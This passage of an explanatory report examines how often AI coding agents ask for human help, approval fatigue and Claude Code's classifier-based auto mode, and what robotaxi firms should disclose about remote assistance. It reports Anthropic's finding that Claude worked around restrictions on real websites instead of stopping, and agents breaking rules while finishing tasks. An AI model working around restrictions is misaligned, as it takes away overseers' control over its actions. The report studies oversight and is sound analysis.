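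### How often agents ask

Ji and colleagues tested whether agents become more careful when a mistake could do more damage. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an unused copy of some code. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared live system. Five combinations of a model and a coding program carried out the instructions, with no person approving their actions.

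The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it could affect a live system. The threshold rule implies a much larger difference. The share of actions that were correct and went no further than necessary fell from 67.9 percent when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6 percent when it described the target most vaguely. Only the wording of the instruction indicated the danger, and newer models have since overtaken most of those tested, so the result may not hold for today's best agents.

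Models asked in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs, depending on both the model and the program around it. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs inside OpenAI's own coding program but in 10.5 percent inside another program, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's program makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it.

The program that manages a model's tools and feeds it information is called a harness. Ji and colleagues say that how often an agent asks depends mainly on its model, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AM-Bench* that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. They tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had seven versions, one with complete instructions and six with something missing or ambiguous, and each combination ran every version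 three times, for 20,160 runs in all. When something was missing or ambiguous, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 percent with the fourth.

| Missing from the instructions | Runs that finished the task | Runs that obeyed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Where to find or send things | 21.0% | 91.9% |
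| What the agent must not do | 77.5% | 4.7% |

A missing goal usually stops the work, so the user notices, but agents missing a rule finished as many tasks as before while breaking it nearly every time. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received full instructions, the share of finished tasks would have risen by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing. Where a rule was missing, compliance with it would have risen by less than five points, because so few agents asked.

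The 4.7 percent reflects the instructions more than the agents, because an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it. The version with ambiguous rules is a fairer test, because the agents had something to ask about. They still broke a rule in more than half of those runs.

### What happens in real work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 real-world sessions with coding agents, collected from developers who had agreed to share their records. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7 percent, for instance by correcting the work or reporting that it had failed.

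A well-timed question would have prevented some of these corrections, but probably far from all. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 other sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. Someone who doesn't yet know what they want can't answer a question about it, and may find a quick first attempt more useful.

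Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude may still have asked rarely, because interruptions are rare too. By Claude's own classification, 35 percent of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

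In some questions, agents also invite the user to settle for less. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person and a coding agent tried to make low-level code run faster. The agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. Every large gain in speed came after the person had refused to accept a supposed limit or pointed the agent to a different part of the system. This is a single project, but it shows why counting an agent's questions can't measure how well it uses human help.

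### How much better the newest models ask

Models have improved rapidly on the test by Trinh and colleagues described earlier, in which they have to notice that essential information is missing. On the test's public leaderboard in early December 2026, GPT-5.4, one of the models in the original study, scored 9.7. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3, and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, 79.7. The score appears to be the percentage of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts. Because the researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, the newer models must be asking much better questions.

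Two features of the test may make the newest models look better than they would in ordinary use. The instructions tell them that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when stuck. Two thirds of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained their models on them.

An agent can't ask everything before it starts, because it discovers some of what it needs to know only while working. In an experiment with database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. Questions that come up later are more of an interruption, because the user may have turned to something else.

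Even so, early questions can be very valuable. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Agents could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but then had to write the software without further help. The researchers tested two of the models under three conditions.

| Tasks that passed every test | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
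|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

If a working program is worth $4,000 to the client and a faulty one is worth nothing, asking questions raised the expected value of GPT-5.6 Luna's work by $1,720 per job. If answering them took two hours of the client's time at $60 an hour, it would cost $120. The simulated client was more patient and consistent than many real ones, but real clients would have to be far less helpful than it was for the questions to cost more than they gained.

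For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking questions closed about 62 percent of the gap between having no extra information and having the full requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it closed about half. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, passed 67 percent of the tasks after asking. Li and colleagues had instructed the agents to clarify important details, so the results show how much asking can help but don't measure how often agents would ask unprompted.

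Developers can also reduce the burden on users by training systems to choose better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods that ask about equally often can differ substantially in how well they identify when a question is needed.

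### When an agent should simply stop

Some failures have little to do with missing information. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction is a much clearer signal than a vague instruction, so asking better questions wouldn't be enough to solve this problem.

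The report shows a failure to stop, but not that the cost of human help caused it. Training that rewards finished tasks is a more plausible explanation. Ji and colleagues argue that such rewards encourage models to act when they should hold back, though their experiment didn't test this.

### Why asking for approval so often stops working

Many coding agents have asked the user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

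Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence. In a controlled study, which gives stronger evidence, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

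At that rate, reviewing every command is a poor use of people's time. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, users spend about 20 hours reviewing for every dangerous command they catch.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to check commands and goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the gap is large enough that the conclusion probably holds. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, but agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps wouldn't keep them safe.

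Anthropic also has a commercial reason to remove approval prompts, whether or not people review them well. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes for review, although more productive teams may be more likely to adopt it. In this case, fewer requests for approval may be both more profitable and safer.

Experienced users had already moved away from approving every step. In the February study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring is feasible for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted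 more than 45 minutes, longer than the half hour that people could keep effective watch in the experiments Bainbridge cited.

People pay more attention when the agent asks them to approve a plan than when it asks about a single command. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or priorities, not safety, but they show that users read the plans. A developer who wants a person's judgment on a risky job would do better to have the agent ask once about the plan than 50 times about its steps, as long as it asks again if the plan changes.

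## What should companies have to disclose about human help?

Most figures about human help look better when a machine requests less of it. The exception is the number of harmful cases in which the machine requested no help, so a company that publishes anything about human help should have to publish that number too. For years, California instead required companies to report how often their self-driving software switched off, a figure that can mislead in the same way.

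### What California's disengagement reports counted

Companies testing self-driving vehicles in California had to report their disengagements every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, defines a disengagement as deactivating the autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology or because safety required it. In a car with a test driver, the driver then took control. Companies didn't have to file these reports for vehicles under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

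Remote assistance leaves the autonomous mode on, so it didn't count as a disengagement. Cruise's cars could therefore request help about a thousand times as often per mile in 2023 as they had disengaged in 2018 without having become worse at driving.

Comparisons between companies were also unreliable. A company testing on quiet suburban streets would report fewer disengagements than one using the same software in central San Francisco. Companies also had to judge whether safety had required each takeover. If a test driver braked for a cyclist, one company might report it, while another might leave it out because it believed the car would have stopped anyway.

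A published count can also make test drivers slower to step in. Suppose a driver has 100 doubtful moments in a month and takes over every time. If the driver waits one more second to see what the car does, 80 of these moments may resolve themselves, and the company would then report 20 takeovers instead of 100. But in those 20, the driver has a second less to prevent a crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the reports in April 2026, for a different reason. According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters had argued that companies might overreport routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed to replace the old reports with reports of system failures in which a test driver took over.

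The new definition may miss some of the most important cases. A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the software from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". If the software misclassifies one red light with high confidence and the test driver brakes, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old rules would have counted that takeover because it was needed for safety.

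Companies must now also report their total mileage and "immobilizations". An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. Each report includes how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. This is useful, but the definition leaves out a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while it waits for an agent's answer and then drives on. Only about 60 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would have counted, because in the rest the cars drove on by themselves.

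### Thirty interventions a day or 21 a year

In a footnote to its February letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) pointed out a large discrepancy in disengagement counts. Reuters had reported in 2021 that an anonymous former remote operator said he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. That is more than the 21 disengagements Waymo reported for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles.

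The definitions could account for the whole gap, though the letter calls the explanation unclear. If the operator was suggesting paths to cars that stayed in autonomous mode, none of his interventions belonged in the state's count, even if he called them disengagements. He may also have worked on Waymo's service near Phoenix, Arizona, which California's reports didn't cover. Or Waymo may have judged many takeovers unnecessary for safety and left them out. The discrepancy is therefore only weak evidence that Waymo reported falsely, though it strongly suggests that the official figure couldn't show how much people helped.

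### Seven measures and how a company could game them

| Measure | What it reveals | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | How often the software asks for help | Raise the threshold for asking, or combine several questions into one request |
| Interventions per mile | How often people change what the vehicle does | Have the car propose a plan, so that the agent only approves it |
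| Agent-hours per mile | How much labour remote help takes | Give the work to staff with a different job title, or employ too few agents |
| Response time at the 99th percentile | The wait that only one request in 100 exceeds | Start the clock when an agent opens the request, or count "please wait" as an answer |
| Requests unanswered in a surge | Whether the staff can cope when many vehicles call at once | Cancel waiting requests, or tell the cars to stop asking |
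| Harmful cases with no request | Whether vehicles fail to ask when they should | Define harm narrowly, or have cars send requests and drive on without waiting |
| Errors after human advice | How reliable the agents' answers are | Check few answers, or add easy questions to the total |

Markey and many others have asked for the number of help requests per mile, but publishing that figure alone is risky because it would fall if cars had a higher threshold for requesting help or drove more easy miles. A regulator could check it against a random sample of cases in which cars didn't request help.

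The number of interventions per mile depends on what the car would have done without the person. In the Austin school bus case, the Waymo car had stopped, and it drove past the bus because the agent answered "No". That answer was an intervention if the software had planned to wait, but if it had planned to go once somebody confirmed, the company could say that the agent had changed nothing. Such a definition can hide a lot of human help, as Presto's "non-intervention" rate did by leaving out its remote workers.

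Agent-hours per mile is harder to manipulate, because it can be checked against payroll records. It also gives a company little reason to suppress individual requests, because an agent's hour on duty counts the same whether the agent answers 10 requests or 50. One more request raises the figure only if the company has to hire. But a low figure may just mean the company has too few agents, so the figure needs to appear next to response times.

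Average response times can hide long waits. Suppose a service answers 9,800 of its 10,000 daily requests in five seconds and the other 200 in ten minutes. The average is 17 seconds, which a company could truthfully describe as "a matter of seconds", but the 99th percentile is ten minutes.

Even the 99th-percentile response time may barely change after a disaster if the company calculates it over a whole year. At 10,000 requests a day, 5,000 late answers on the evening of a blackout are only 0.14 percent of the year's total. Companies should therefore also report figures for their worst hour, including how many requests waited more than two minutes and how many vehicles stood still in traffic. The vehicle count matters because a company could reduce unanswered requests by programming its cars to stand still without asking for help.

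The number of harmful cases with no request is the only measure in the table that gets worse when a car fails to request help it needs. All the others can improve. Response times, for example, can fall because fewer requests mean shorter queues. But serious cases are rare, which makes trends hard to detect. If a fleet has four a year on average, it will have between two and six in about four years out of five by chance alone, so a fall from six to two is weak evidence of improvement. Including less severe cases, such as illegally passing a school bus or delaying an ambulance, would make trends visible sooner.

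A company should publish errors that follow human advice separately for each type of question. If agents make ten errors in 10,000 answers to difficult questions, their error rate is 0.1 percent. Adding 90,000 checks of whether a cabin is clean, all of them correct, would cut the overall rate to 0.01 percent without making any car safer.

The first two measures are safer to disclose only to a regulator, at least until they can be published alongside reliable counts of harm. The other five could be public. A company that cut requests by raising its systems' threshold for asking for help would then risk a visible rise in harmful cases. A company whose systems prevented harm by asking more often could show the benefit.

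### The law in late 2026

No American rule described here requires a robotaxi company to publish any of these seven measures. California comes closest, with DMV rules from April that require companies to train and certify their remote assistants and tell the department who they are. Assistants need a valid driving licence, but the DMV told a legislative committee that a foreign one is enough. SFMTA supported individual permits for remote assistants and remote drivers, and wanted both to be available to police officers investigating a crash. It doubted that the proposed rules on remote driving were adequate.

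Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line to Waymo, which would now be a clear violation. The DMV can now respond to violations by restricting a company's fleet size, area or hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

California's SB 1246 adds further requirements from July 2028. Its full text, which GovBuddy reproduces, covers staffing as well as communications capacity. Companies must have enough remote drivers or assistants to "immediately respond" to any request for support, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the connection. The act doesn't define "immediately". Companies must also report quarterly on how they handled fleetwide failures, blocked roads and requests from emergency officials, and the DMV must publish summary statistics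 for each company. Companies must record how quickly field crews arrive, but not how quickly remote agents answer the cars.

According to the act's introduction, anyone "providing remote input" to a vehicle must be in the United States for public safety, because of latency. The binding text requires this only of remote drivers, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines. Reason Foundation had objected that an early draft treated drivers and assistants alike despite their very different tasks, and argued for performance rules instead of fixed requirements. The final act moves some way in that direction. Its duty to respond immediately is a performance rule, unlike the one-to-three staffing ratio in the first version.

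The fines are small compared with the cost of spare staff. A city can seek up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a field technician immediately, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. If all 63 cars that people had to retrieve during the blackout had drawn both maximum fines, Waymo would have owed $945,000. Keeping 30 extra agents on duty all year would cost about $14 million by the earlier estimate. The permit is a stronger incentive, but it relies on self-certification. The DMV cannot renew or expand a robotaxi company's permit unless the company certifies that it meets the staffing rule.

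Markey's federal proposals have made little visible progress. In January, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries, but apparently not requests for help. wtfvote.us' *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), a page from the spring, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a separate bill that would set standards for remote agents' location, qualifications and latency, and include "robust reporting requirements". He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

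Representative Kevin Mullin, who sponsored the House version, introduced another bill in July to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Any of these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. The act makes it a crime for regulated companies to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they must provide. That could make confidential reports more reliable, but the act leaves detailed reporting requirements to later regulations. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

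China has regulated staffing more directly. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued guidelines that set the ratio of one remote worker to three driverless taxis, which has since been loosened. The guidelines also required vehicles to store data from at least 90 seconds before a crash, including any remote commands. An investigator could use this record to check whether a person's instruction preceded the crash, but it doesn't show the public how often requests or errors occur.

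The European Union requires more public information about content moderators than any of these places requires about remote agents. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must report twice a year how many moderators they have for each official EU language, what qualifications and support the moderators have, and how accurate moderation is. Without this rule, outsiders might not know that TikTok had only six moderators for Estonian. Platforms must also report the median time they take to act on reports of illegal content, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. A robotaxi rule could copy the staffing disclosures and add the 99th percentile response time.

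### How strong is the case for secrecy?

The companies that explained why they refused to give Markey request rates cited trade secrets, differing definitions or security. The trade secret argument is strongest for detailed data. A breakdown of requests by city, time and cause could show a competitor which problems Waymo had solved and where it planned to expand. A national total published a year later would be much less useful to a competitor.

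Companies also apply the argument inconsistently. In its letter to Markey, Waymo calls the ratio of agents to vehicles confidential but gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. Waymo and Zoox let the federal regulator publish their written descriptions of crashes, which contain more sensitive detail than an annual count of late answers would.

Companies' definitions differ, which is a good reason for a regulator to set a single one, as the DMV has done for immobilizations. This may not remove every difference, since platforms that use the European template for moderation reports still define violations differently. For robotaxis, a regulator would at least have to specify when a request begins, whether a request counts if the software resolves it before an agent responds, and which staff count as agents.

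Security is a better reason to withhold procedures than results. An attacker could use a description of how agents log in, or the exact number of simultaneous requests that would overwhelm them, but would gain little from knowing the 99th percentile response time on ordinary days.

Aurora offered to brief Markey's staff in a way that protected its confidential information, and Tesla was willing to discuss alternatives "through the appropriate channels". Waymo objected to sharing the data in a letter that had no legal protection and might become public. A regulator could meet these objections by collecting the detailed logs in confidence and publishing only totals.

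Confidential reporting works only if the regulator can check what it receives. The California State Assembly says the DMV took away Cruise's permit after the October 2023 crash because of claims that the company had paused a video before it showed the car dragging the pedestrian. A regulator should therefore be able to demand the original logs instead of relying on a company's presentation of them. The DMV's new rules partly address this by letting it request specific information about incidents.

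### What Waymo's audit covered

In 2025, the German testing and certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors spent several days at one of the company's centres observing training and daily work. They also assessed cybersecurity and whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo reports that its policies and practices followed the AVSC guide, and believes it was the first company to have such an audit.

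The audit offers some reassurance that Waymo's agents don't secretly drive the cars. But the guide is an industry document, and Aurora, one of the companies it covers, wrote that it had "led the charge" to define remote assistance. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman says the guide needs a lot of work and strongly disagrees with anyone who uses it to claim that remote assistants have no role in safety.

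Waymo's summary includes no error rate, request count or test of a surge in requests. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, and the blackout overwhelmed its agents the following month. The audit could have been accurate about training and procedures and still missed the risk of a surge.

In an audit of results, the auditors, not the company, would choose a random sample of answers from the logs and judge each against the recorded scene. If agents make one error in 1,000 answers, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten errors. Checking the sample at a minute per answer would take about 167 hours and cost about $9,000 at $54 an hour, a small sum for a company of Waymo's size. The auditors could also recalculate the published figures and look at cases where the cars sent no request.

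### Testing a surge before it happens

SFMTA wants emergency rehearsals. A regulator could also test the request queue by sending a company's agents 300 recorded scenes at once, as if 300 cars had reached dark traffic lights. Agents would answer real requests first. At 30 seconds per answer, the drill would take only two and a half hours of agents' time in total.

In the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles, having 50 agents on duty instead of 20 would cut the time to clear those requests from about 20 minutes to about four. The regulator could publish that time, along with the number of requests that waited more than two minutes and whether staff still answered the emergency line within 30 seconds. It would have to choose the hour without warning the company, which could otherwise bring in extra staff.

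Recorded scenes can't test what happens when the mobile network fails too, as it might after an earthquake. SB 1246 excuses companies from responding immediately in that situation, and extra agents couldn't help cars they couldn't reach. A drill for lost connections would have to test the cars themselves, by cutting the link to a few on a closed course and checking whether they stop somewhere that leaves room for a fire engine.
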